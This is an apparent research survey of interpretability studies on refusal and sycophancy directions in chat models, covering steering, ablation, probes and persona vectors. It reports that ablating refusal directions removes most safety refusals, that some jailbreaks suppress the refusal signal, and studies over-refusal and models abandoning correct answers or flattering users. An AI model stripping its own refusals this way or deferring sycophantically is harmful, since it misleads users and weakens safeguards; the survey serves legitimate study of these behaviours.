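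Wollschläger and colleagues don't establish that the directions they found work through fully separate mechanisms. They trained all the directions towards the same target replies, which they had generated using the mean difference, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms. Their condition also compares the directions only with each other, at the last token of the prompt, so two directions could meet it and still feed into the same later step that produces the refusal.

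### Recognising harm and declining to help

The most natural candidates for two such signals are that a request is harmful and that the model is going to decline. The usual recipe mixes them, because it compares harmful prompts that the model mostly refuses with harmless ones that it mostly answers. This contrast splits into two parts:

μ(harmful, refused) − μ(harmless, answered)
= [μ(harmful, refused) − μ(harmful, answered)]
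+ [μ(harmful, answered) − μ(harmless, answered)]

The first bracket changes only the response, and the second changes only the prompt's harmfulness. Separating the two requires prompts that the model gets wrong, which are harmful prompts that it answers and harmless prompts that it refuses.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these contrasts differ. The usual direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 with the difference between refused and answered harmful prompts, and only 0.10 with the same difference for harmless prompts. If the usual direction represented refusal alone, both values should be close to 1. Even these cleaner contrasts are imperfect, because the harmful requests a model refuses may be more blatant than those it answers.

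In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the harmfulness and refusal signals by token position. They had found that chat models refuse far less often when the template markers after the request are missing, which suggests that refusal forms at those markers. So they compared activations in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the request and at the last marker before the reply.

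At the last token of the request, harmful prompts that the model mistakenly answered lay closer to the cluster of refused harmful prompts than to the cluster of answered harmless prompts. Harmless prompts that it mistakenly refused lay closer to the answered harmless cluster. At the last marker of the template, the pattern reversed, and both groups lay closer to the cluster that had received the same response. The clusters therefore mainly reflect harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the template.

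Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. But adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so the ordinary steering test could not distinguish them.

They therefore designed a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the unsteered model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, the unsteered model answered "Certainly", and subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No".

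This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm intact. The correct answer for a harmless request is "No", which is also a word of refusal, so a direction that simply promotes such words would produce it whatever the model had concluded. Zhao and colleagues told a reader who asked about this that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name, and that the direction may directly elicit words that mean refusal. One direction may therefore promote both declining to help and saying "No", even though these are different behaviours.

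The harmfulness direction is also ambiguous, because harmful and harmless requests use different words. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that similar directions separated the two kinds of prompt very well even near the start of a model's training, when it had learned almost nothing. The paper's explanation is that a few telltale words are enough to separate them. Word choice could therefore explain some of the clustering at the end of the request, though it is harder to see how it would explain the switch from "No" to "Certainly".

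The two signals can also diverge without any steering. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Further training that made a model accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. *HARC* (2026) builds on this separation with a training method that links the two directions, so that a model that recognises harm is more likely to refuse.

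The remaining disagreement concerns the template markers, where both groups took activations. The findings of Zhao and colleagues imply that refused harmless prompts should resemble refused harmful ones there, but the cosine of 0.10 reported by Joad and colleagues suggests that they barely do. The two groups used different models and different prompts, and neither set of results shows which difference matters.

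### Different kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. A user may ask about a missing attachment, request a drawing from a model that only writes text, or ask the model about its childhood. Joad and colleagues assembled 11 categories of prompts that call for some form of non-compliance and computed a mean-difference direction for each. Seven categories concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes, and four concern requests that the model can't properly fulfil.

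In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The similarity between the directions for hate speech and help with crimes reached 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and one of the safety categories were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Sampling error can't explain these differences, because directions from different samples of the same category had similarities of at least 0.95. If anything, the method makes the categories look more alike, since it computes all but one of the directions by subtracting an average taken from the same pool of harmless prompts.

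Steering with each of these 11 directions had much the same effect. At the highest strength, each made Gemma refuse 98 to 100% of harmful prompts and 88 to 100% of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob that makes the model refuse more prompts of every kind.

But at this strength nearly every prompt produces a refusal, so there is little room for the directions to differ. At a lower strength, the four directions unrelated to safety caused refusals on 38 to 40% of harmless prompts, and the other seven on 56 to 82%. The near-identical effects are therefore mostly limited to strong steering. The baseline is also doubtful, because Joad and colleagues chose the prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse half of the harmless ones, yet Gemma refused only 20 to 29% of them with weak steering towards refusal.

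The directions changed the reasons Gemma gave for refusing. With the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, all of its refusals cited its limits as an AI. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% said that the request was unclear. With most of the safety directions, the usual reason was harm or illegality. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3-8B, where the direction for questions that treat the model as a person most often produced safety refusals (48%).

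These differences might reflect the topics of the prompts. To test this, Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts behind a direction to keep the topic but call for a different kind of refusal. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. When safety prompts were turned into unclear requests, refusals of the intended kind fell from 14 to 11. Three rewrites that turned other kinds of prompts into safety prompts each added between 4 and 7 safety refusals. The reason for refusing is therefore partly separable from the topic, but only one of the six rewrites changed it much.

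### Removing one kind of refusal direction

The directions differed much more under ablation than under strong steering. The table gives the percentage of refused prompts, pooled from all 11 categories, that the model no longer refused after ablation.

| Direction ablated | Qwen-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 1.3 | 0.0 | 17.6 |
| Help with crimes | 48.3 | 14.1 | 39.1 |
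| General safety (WildGuardMix) | 12.5 | 1.8 | 14.1 |
| Separate WildGuardMix sample | 87.1 | 75.8 | 60.5 |
| Equal mix of all 11 categories (average of five samples) | 35.0 | 45.8 | 37.9 |

In Qwen-7B, directions from a single category removed between 0 and 92% of refusals. The strongest came from XSTest, a benchmark that pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar. In Gemma, none removed more than 14.1%. The best direction that Joad and colleagues found by any method removed 81% of refusals in Gemma and 70% in Llama. A single direction can therefore account for most refusals in these models, but the right one is not easy to find. Mixing the categories equally doesn't guarantee finding it, since directions from five mixed samples in Qwen removed between 17 and 64% of refusals.

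Joad and colleagues also state that ablating a safety direction nearly eliminates safety refusals. They base this on a different direction and different test prompts from those behind the 1.8 to 14.1% in the third row, which it seems to contradict. Ablating the direction in the fourth row has the effect they describe, removing 64.5 to 95.7% of the refusals in the seven safety and content-policy categories, depending on the model. In Gemma, it removed 95.7% of these refusals but only 25% of those in the other four categories.

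One safety direction nearly eliminates Gemma's safety refusals, while another from the same dataset hardly affects them. Joad and colleagues filtered the prompts for the successful direction by the dataset's own labels, and those for the other by the tested model's responses. It is unclear why the filtering method should matter so much, especially since directions from different WildGuardMix samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 in a separate check. Until someone explains the gap, the failure of a single-category direction is poor evidence that its category has its own mechanism.

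The difference between safety refusals and other refusals is better supported, because it persists even for directions that work well. Gemma's best direction removed 97% of refusals in the safety and content-policy categories and 41% in the other four categories.

Over-refusal may also be partly separate from the refusal of harmful requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmless tasks with alarming content, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". The direction for these mistaken refusals varied from task to task and had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests. Ablating the harmful-request direction reduced correct refusals from 68% to 20%, a larger drop than in over-refusals. Steering with a separate direction for each task eliminated the over-refusals and preserved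 more correct refusals than ablation did.

### What "a single direction" can still mean

The weakest version of the claim is that one direction is enough to control refusal. This holds for refusals of harmful requests in many chat models, including those Arditi and colleagues tested. The direction is not unique, since any direction from a good cone also works. The results for Gemma show that the claim doesn't fully extend to other kinds of refusal.

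A stronger reading is that every kind of refusal shares one component, and that steering works because each direction contains some of it. This is plausible for the safety categories, whose directions mostly overlap a good deal, but it fits the full set of 11 less well. The direction for incomplete requests has a cosine similarity of 0.127 with the general safety direction. Joad and colleagues steered with vectors scaled to length 1, so adding 100 units of the incomplete-request direction adds about 13 units of the safety direction. Adding 10 units of the safety direction by itself led Gemma to refuse 25% of harmless prompts, and 30 units led it to refuse 59%. But 100 units of the incomplete-request direction led it to refuse 88%, far more than 13 units of the safety direction should produce.

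Something else must cause most of that effect. The two directions might converge in later layers, or strong steering might produce different behaviours that the classifier counts as the same one, since it can label a request for clarification as a refusal. Joad and colleagues favour the explanation that the directions share a set of sparse-autoencoder latents, which depends on how faithfully those latents reconstruct the directions.

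The evidence is against refusal having a single mechanism. Recognising harm and producing words of refusal respond differently to the same test, and removing several independent directions stops more refusals than removing one. The number of mechanisms is still unknown, and we can't find it by counting directions, because a cone contains infinitely many directions and could still surround a single signal.

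## Can sycophancy be traced to a direction and steered?

Researchers can find a refusal direction using requests alone, because chat models refuse most harmful requests. No type of request triggers sycophancy as reliably, so researchers usually compare sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies. Steering with the resulting vectors changes how often models agree with users, but the effects are smaller and less consistent than for refusal.

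### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tested an influential early method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They used chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For sycophancy, they used 1,000 multiple-choice questions in which one of two answers suits the user's views. In one, a devout Sikh asks which view the model agrees with more: that Sikh teachings are essential for spiritual fulfilment, or that they are one path among several.

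They made two copies of each question, one ending with the letter of the sycophantic answer and the other with the remaining letter. They then recorded the activation a at that letter and averaged the differences:

v = average of [a(question, sycophantic letter) − a(question, other letter)]

The two copies differ only in their last token, so the topic and the user's description cancel. The letters A and B cancel only if each is the sycophantic answer about equally often. A single letter is enough to distinguish a sycophantic answer from a non-sycophantic one because it commits the model to an answer. When Panickssery and colleagues let Llama 2 continue after the letter, it usually justified that answer, even where it would normally disagree with the user.

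To steer, they added a multiple of v at every token after the user's prompt. When a user suggested eating only dessert, the 7B model called it a great idea with v added and advised against it with v subtracted.

The measured effects were less clear. On 50 new multiple-choice questions, the 13B model gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.63. Subtracting v lowered this to 0.56, but adding v also lowered it, to 0.60. In the 7B model, the probability fell from 0.69 to 0.54 with v subtracted and to 0.62 with v added. Panickssery and colleagues write that CAA consistently steers all seven behaviours they tested, but in these results adding v did not increase sycophancy in either model. For comparison, their vector for accepting correction moved the 13B model from 0.57 to 0.45 when subtracted and to 0.83 when added.

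The multiple-choice test may be part of the reason, since instructions barely changed its scores either. Telling the 13B model to be agreeable raised its score to 0.67, and telling it to think for itself lowered the score to 0.60. On open-ended questions, where GPT-4 rated the 7B model's sycophancy out of 10, subtracting v lowered the average from 0.58 to 0.26, and adding v raised it to 1.26. All three averages are close to the bottom of the scale.

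Panickssery and colleagues also compared steering with fine-tuning, which is further training on examples. Fine-tuning the 7B model on the non-sycophantic answers reduced its multiple-choice score to 0.29, and subtracting v as well did not reduce it further. On open-ended questions, the fine-tuned model scored 0.58, and subtracting v reduced that to 0.42. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of *steering llama 2 with contrastive activation additions* concludes that fine-tuning basically removes sycophancy and that steering adds nothing, which fits the multiple-choice results but not the open-ended ones.

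### Persona vectors

CAA needs a labelled set of questions for each behaviour. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, automated the process so that it starts from a written description of a trait. Later work applies their method with small variations, and the main steps are these:

1. Describe the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, describe sycophancy as deferring excessively to the user's views, agreeing regardless of evidence and avoiding honest pushback.
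2. Write opposing system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation, and questions likely to bring out the trait. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses five versions of each instruction and 20 questions.
3. Let the model answer the questions under both kinds of instruction, and discard replies that don't show the intended behaviour. For sycophancy, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, compared replies written under sycophantic instructions with replies written under plain helpful ones.
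4. Average the activations over all the tokens of each reply, then take the mean difference between the two groups.

Unlike CAA, this method uses the model's own replies. But the two groups of replies can differ in tone, length and enthusiasm as well as agreement, and the vector includes these differences too. The comparison group may also contain some sycophancy. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that replies leaned sycophantic even when the model was instructed to be neutral.

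Chen and colleagues reported that adding such vectors controls sycophancy and other traits. Zeng and colleagues then tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, using a language model to rate each trait from 0 to 100. They could steer sycophancy in both models. In gpt-oss-20b, the strongest steering raised the sycophancy score by an average of 32.7 points across the layers they tested.

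It is unclear how much of this gain is specific to sycophancy. Zeng and colleagues didn't compare their vectors with random ones of the same length, and gpt-oss-20b rated its own replies. Hyperbole rose most in both models, and several of the other most steerable traits were also exaggerated ways of writing. Some vectors had the opposite of their intended effect. For example, adding the humour vector to gpt-oss-20b lowered its humour score by 27.4 points.

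A persona vector can also serve as a monitor. The experimenter measures the component of each activation along the vector and treats a high value as a sign of the trait. Chen and colleagues reported that this works for the traits they studied. Bohacek and colleagues object that one projection can indicate that a behaviour is present but is a poor measure of its strength. A monitor can also detect the large change caused by an instruction to flatter the user but fail to predict whether the model will give in to an ordinary objection.

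### Steering attention heads

CAA and persona vectors both change the residual stream. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other parts of the network are better places to steer. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head copies its own selection of information from earlier tokens. Genadi and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream and on the outputs of each MLP and each head in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B.

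They defined sycophancy as a model answering a TruthfulQA question correctly, then switching to a wrong answer after the user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?"

The probes distinguished sycophantic from firm dialogues in all three kinds of component. In Gemma, accuracy peaked at 99.6% in the residual stream and 97.3% in the MLPs, but only a small group of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, gave high accuracy. The probes may partly be detecting differences in wording. In Genadi and colleagues' example, the sycophantic reply opens with an apology and the firm one with "I understand your doubt, but", so a probe could score well by recognising the apology. Accuracy was already high in the early layers, which fits this explanation.

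They then steered the models with the probe weights. The table shows the percentage of correct first answers that the models changed to wrong ones after the objection.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction in the heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Random direction in the MLPs | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| Probe direction in the heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
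| Probe direction in the MLPs | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

In Llama, steering the attention heads halved the sycophancy rate, while the probe directions in the MLPs and the residual stream did no better than random directions. The random directions lowered the rate by 7 to 9 points, so a drop of that size isn't evidence of a sycophancy direction.

The percentages make the result for Gemma look much stronger than it is. They are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, on which Gemma would have abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it. The same intervention lowered the rate from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU questions, but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC.

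Genadi and colleagues compared the 32 heads in Gemma with the highest probe accuracy to the 32 with the lowest to see why these heads matter. While the model wrote its second answer, the high-accuracy heads attended mostly to the later part of the dialogue, including the user's objection and the model's own apology, whereas the low-accuracy heads attended more evenly to the whole dialogue. Steering may therefore reduce the objection's influence on the new answer, although attention patterns alone can't establish this.

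Sycophancy may still be steerable in the residual stream, because the heads write to that stream. In Llama, a head's output passes through a fixed matrix before being added to the stream, so shifting the output by a constant vector adds a corresponding constant vector to the stream. Steering several heads is therefore equivalent to adding particular vectors at several layers. The direction from a probe trained on the stream itself failed, but Genadi and colleagues didn't try a mean difference there.

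They also compared their direction with an earlier truthfulness direction. Steering Gemma towards truthfulness improved its first and second answers but barely changed how often it abandoned correct ones. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was −0.22, so resisting an objection seems to involve more than a general tendency to answer accurately.

### A test that found no usable direction

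A direction can appear to predict sycophancy merely because the experimenter tested it on the examples used to compute it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, designed a test to rule this out. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then challenged the answers by expressing doubt, claiming expertise, acting upset, or saying that everyone else disagreed. The models replaced correct answers with wrong ones in 41.8% and 43.1% of these exchanges, respectively.

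Aamir and Bin Adil recorded the residual stream at the last token before the second answer, after the model had processed the objection. For each question with both outcomes, they subtracted the average activation when the model held firm from the average when it gave in, then averaged these differences over questions to get the direction. Comparing outcomes within a question prevents the direction from merely separating easy topics from hard ones.

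They scored each direction by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of giving in has a larger component along it than a randomly chosen case of holding firm. A useless direction scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The test had four parts:

1. They computed the direction without one question, tested it on that question, and repeated this for every question. Leaving out single exchanges wouldn't be enough, because exchanges about the same question are nearly identical.
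2. They shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the whole procedure, to find the scores that meaningless labels produce.
3. They ran the same procedure on a contrast that certainly exists, between prompts with and without an objection.
4. They set the pass mark in advance. The direction had to score at least 0.70 and also exceed the average for shuffled labels by two standard deviations.

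A pilot with 52 exchanges in Qwen showed why these precautions matter. The direction scored 0.81 on the exchanges used to compute it, but only 0.53 on questions left out of the computation. With 1,536 numbers per activation and so few examples, a mean difference can separate almost any two groups.

In the full experiment, Qwen's best layer scored 0.582. This was slightly above the shuffled-label threshold of 0.574, but it was the best of 28 layers and far below 0.70. Llama's best layer scored 0.548, below its shuffled-label threshold of 0.581. The control direction scored 1.000 in both models.

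The control shows that the procedure can find a large difference, but the control was an easy test because prompts with an objection are longer and contain different words. Aamir and Bin Adil had only 48 questions with both outcomes for Qwen and 40 for Llama. They calculate that a direction scoring 0.62 to 0.65 would have exceeded the shuffled-label thresholds. The experiment therefore makes a strong linear signal at this position unlikely in these two models, though there could be a weak one.

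They tested only whether the behaviour could be predicted at this position. They didn't try to steer it there because they describe prediction as a prerequisite for steering. But adding a vector could make every reply more agreeable even if the vector's natural strength is the same when the model gives in as when it holds firm.

### Steering with sceptical personas

If sycophancy had one special direction, vectors built for other purposes should affect it much less than that direction does. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues tested this in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), steering Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B with role vectors from a published library. Each role vector is the model's average activation when it plays a character minus its average when it acts as its usual assistant self. No sycophancy data went into the vectors, but Kelkar and colleagues used some to choose the steering strength.

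They compared the roles with a CAA vector made from about 2,000 labelled pairs. In the test, the user states a position on a philosophical question, and the model picks one of two answers. The main measure was

log p(answer matching the user) − log p(other answer)

which was +1.01 in Gemma and +3.00 in Qwen before steering. They also counted how often the model chose the matching answer. The table shows the changes from steering, with the second measure in percentage points.

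| Vector | Gemma, log ratio | Gemma, answers | Qwen, log ratio | Qwen, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, subtracted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random, at the roles' strength | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |
| Random, at CAA's strength | −0.22 | −0.5 | −1.10 | −5.3 |

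Measured by the log ratio, the three roles averaged 68% of CAA's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. Measured by the models' actual answers, they had 103% of CAA's effect in Gemma but only 62% in Qwen. In Qwen, the Judge vector lowered the log ratio nearly as much as CAA did but changed few answers.

All the role vectors had cosine similarities with the CAA vector below 0.17 in absolute value, so they were nearly orthogonal to it. They may still work through the same mechanism, because later layers can convert one direction into another, as they do for refusal, and even a small shared component can have a large effect.

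Steering with Skeptic or Judge didn't make Qwen reject true statements. It answered correctly on all eight true and eight false claims with either vector, as it did without steering. The test was small, and the AI reviewer that graded the replies wasn't blinded to which vector had produced each one.

### How specific is the steering?

In Qwen, ten random vectors at CAA's strength lowered the log ratio by 1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.83. CAA's effect was only about one standard deviation larger, which is a reason for caution. Possibly any disturbance makes the model's choice less certain, which moves a log ratio of +3.00 towards zero and counts as less sycophancy. Qwen's answers are better evidence that CAA has a specific effect, because random vectors changed far fewer of them than CAA did. In Gemma, random vectors had little effect on either measure.

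The roles' names were also a poor guide to their effects. Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator should have made the models more agreeable, but in Gemma they raised the log ratio by an average of only 0.03. Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Gemma by steering towards Contrarian or Scientist, but in Qwen by steering away from them. The largest reduction in Qwen, 2.41, came from the Assistant Axis, a direction that combines 275 role contrasts.

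Similarity between vectors predicted their effects no better. In Gemma, the Judge and Peacekeeper vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.65, yet Judge lowered the log ratio by 0.56 and Peacekeeper by only 0.05.

A sycophancy vector may also contain other traits. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) compared CAA vectors for sycophancy and for personality traits in small Llama and Qwen models. In preliminary results, the sycophancy vector was most similar to the one for extraversion. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) used prompts instead, giving 13 open models different characters to play, and found that in many of the models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic.

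A vector that lowers a model's sycophancy score doesn't necessarily represent sycophancy. It could make the model more critical, less friendly or less certain, any of which can lower the score. To show that the vector is specific to sycophancy, an experimenter would have to compare its effects with those of random vectors of the same length and vectors for related traits, and check that the model still agrees with users who are right.

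### Why the results disagree

The experiments measured different behaviours. Panickssery et al. and Kelkar et al. mostly tested whether a model adopts the user's opinion on questions without an agreed answer. Genadi et al. and Aamir & Bin Adil tested whether a model abandons a correct answer after an objection. Researchers have not settled whether agreement, flattery and opinion-matching share a direction, so success with one is only weak evidence about another.

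Even giving in to objections may have several causes. Aamir and Bin Adil found that Qwen gave in most often to plain doubt (49.7%, against 37.7% when the user was upset), whereas Llama gave in most often when the user was upset (52.4%, against 37.8% for plain doubt). If different objections act through different signals, a direction averaged over all four kinds of objection would capture each only weakly.

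The token position from which activations are taken probably explains more of the disagreement between studies. CAA and persona vectors come from tokens where the model has already begun to agree or disagree, so they can include the wording of agreement. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a signal before the model had written anything. Detecting a finished apology is much easier than predicting one, which would account for much of the gap between the 99.6% accuracy of Genadi and colleagues' probe and Aamir and Bin Adil's AUROC of 0.58.

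*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) provides some evidence that the wording of a reply matters for steering as well. It compares three mean-difference vectors for giving in on MMLU questions. The vector from replies that combined the answer with a short expression of agreement or disagreement, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake", was the most effective and kept the model's text the most coherent.

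Genadi and colleagues may have had little success in the residual stream because they used a probe direction rather than a mean difference. Marks and Tegmark had already found that probe directions can classify well but steer badly. But this can't explain the result of Aamir and Bin Adil, who used a mean difference.

Results were generally better in larger models. The clearest failure was in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, results were mixed at 3 to 4 billion, and most of the successes were at 7 to 32 billion. However, the experiments also differed in nearly everything else, and in Llama 2, subtracting the CAA vector had a smaller effect on the 13B model than on the 7B one. Testing the effect of size would require applying one method and one definition of sycophancy to several sizes of the same model.

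## Do agreement, flattery and opinion-matching share one direction?

Sycophantic replies often agree with users, flatter them and endorse their opinions at once, so a vector extracted from such replies can affect all three behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues varied agreement and praise independently and concluded that each has its own direction. Flattery separates fairly well from agreement in their experiments, but the separation they found between agreeing with false claims and agreeing with true ones is harder to interpret. Whether agreement on opinions shares a direction with agreement on facts seems to depend on the model.

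### Sorting replies by agreement and truth

In the arithmetic examples, a user who claims to be a maths professor states a belief about a sum and asks what the model believes. A prewritten reply follows, which belongs to one of four categories. For 18 − 12, they are:

| User's claim | Reply repeats the claim | Reply contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (true) | "6": genuine agreement | "5": incorrect disagreement |
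| 5 (false) | "5": sycophantic agreement | "6": correct disagreement |

A reply in any category can include praise such as "You are brilliant". Vennemeyer and colleagues made the user a professor so that praise for a simple sum would always be excessive. They also included remarks such as "You are not exceptional", which don't count as praise, so that a direction for praise couldn't just detect any comment about the user. Eight other datasets cover subjects such as cities, Spanish vocabulary and general factual claims.

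They counted an item as known only if the model gave the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next best answer when asked neutrally, and produced it in at least 80% of 50 sampled replies.

### The angle between the directions

Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour in each of nine datasets, comparing replies that showed the behaviour with all others at the end of the reply. For each behaviour, they then found the main axis that its nine directions shared.

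In Qwen3-30B, the axes for genuine and sycophantic agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose moderately again from layer 30. The praise axis had a similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B.

The directions also became better detectors in the middle layers. If the four categories are equally common, a detector of sycophantic agreement that only recognises agreement has an AUROC of about 0.83, because it can't distinguish sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. The measured scores were about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 but exceeded 0.97 in layers 20 to 30, so the direction in those later layers must contain information about truth as well as agreement.

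However, a cosine near zero doesn't mean that the two kinds of agreement have nothing in common. Suppose we measure all activations relative to the average of the whole dataset. Let g be the midpoint between the averages for genuine and sycophantic agreement, and t half the difference between them. Subtracting the average of all other replies only changes the length of each direction, so:

genuine agreement direction ∝ g + t

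sycophantic agreement direction ∝ g − t

If g and t are perpendicular, the cosine similarity of the two directions is

(‖g‖² − ‖t‖²) / (‖g‖² + ‖t‖²)

The cosine is 0.99 when t is 7% as long as g, and 0.07 when t is 93% as long. Both directions can therefore still contain the same agreement component, g, at layer 25. The cosine falls because t, the difference between repeating a truth and repeating a falsehood, has grown nearly as long as g.

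Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed the directions for one behaviour from the activations and tested whether they could still detect each behaviour. In later layers, detection fell to chance only for the behaviour whose directions they had removed. This adds little to the geometric evidence, since removing one of two nearly perpendicular directions leaves the other almost intact.

### Steering each behaviour

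The table shows how behaviour changed when Vennemeyer and colleagues steered three models with each direction. Changes are in percentage points, averaged over layers. The last column gives the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
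| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

A single vector for agreement in general would have produced these same results, so they are weak evidence that the two kinds of agreement are independent. Before steering, the models agreed with nearly all the true claims and almost none of the false ones, so Vennemeyer and colleagues added the sycophantic-agreement vector and subtracted the genuine-agreement vector. Adding a general agreement vector could raise only sycophantic agreement, because genuine agreement was already near its maximum. Subtracting it could lower only genuine agreement, because sycophantic agreement was already near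 zero.

The case for separating praise from agreement is better, because adding the praise vector could have raised sycophantic agreement, and in the Qwen models it barely did. But the test for praise made the model complete "you are" with an adjective, which a classifier then rated. This shows which adjective the model prefers when it has to describe the user, which might differ from how it flatters users unprompted. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a follow-up on measuring praise, found that most excessive praise was about the quality of the user's work, which this test doesn't cover.

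### Labels defined by truth

In the templated data, sycophantic and genuine replies both repeat the user's claim and differ only in whether the claim is true. The direction that separates them might therefore be an ordinary truth signal, which would exist even if no user had stated a belief. Marks and Tegmark had already found such a signal using factual statements that Vennemeyer and colleagues later adapted for eight of their datasets.

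The sycophancy data in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* shows this problem most clearly. The assistant always agrees, and an example counts as sycophantic if the claim is false. For instance, agreeing that Bruce Darnell served in the US Army counts as honest, while agreeing that he served in the Marine Corps counts as sycophantic. A probe could classify every example correctly by detecting false claims.

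Detecting falsehood alone isn't enough to identify sycophantic agreement in Vennemeyer and colleagues' data, because some of the false replies contradict the user. Adding a signal for falsehood to a signal for agreement is enough, because only sycophantic agreement has both. The paper's detection results therefore don't require a signal specific to deferring to the user.

Other experiments suggest that truth is only part of the explanation. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) derived a direction by contrasting prompts in which the user is wrong with prompts in which the user is right. Within individual attention heads, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.43 to 0.81 with a direction for false statements in general. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), however, probes trained on four kinds of truth transferred among those kinds but not to cases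 where a model changed its answer to match the user's. This fits Genadi and colleagues' finding that truthfulness steering did little to stop Gemma from giving in. The most likely reason Pandey's result differs is that the contrast depends on whether the user's claim is false, not on whether the model gives in.

A probe can also do well on the templates without recognising sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio trained probes on four of the factual subjects and tested them on arithmetic with the same sentence pattern. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on the original subjects and 0.879 on arithmetic. Genuine agreement made up 29% of their non-sycophantic training examples. With that mix, a probe that only recognises agreement would score about 0.86, so the best probe may be detecting little more than agreement on arithmetic. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't test whether their probes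 distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement.

### Tests outside the templates

Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered Qwen3-30B on 2,451 questions from SycophancyEval, a benchmark with more varied prompts. In one prompt, the user asks what is underneath Denver Airport and suggests a secret military base. They didn't filter out questions that the model couldn't answer, so some of the agreement with false claims may reflect ignorance. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each kind of agreement.

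| Intervention | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 6.2 |
| Sycophantic-agreement vector subtracted | 45.3 | 6.0 |
| Sycophantic-agreement vector added | 52.7 | 6.3 |
| Genuine-agreement vector subtracted | 49.6 | 5.3 |
| Genuine-agreement vector added | 50.7 | 9.1 |

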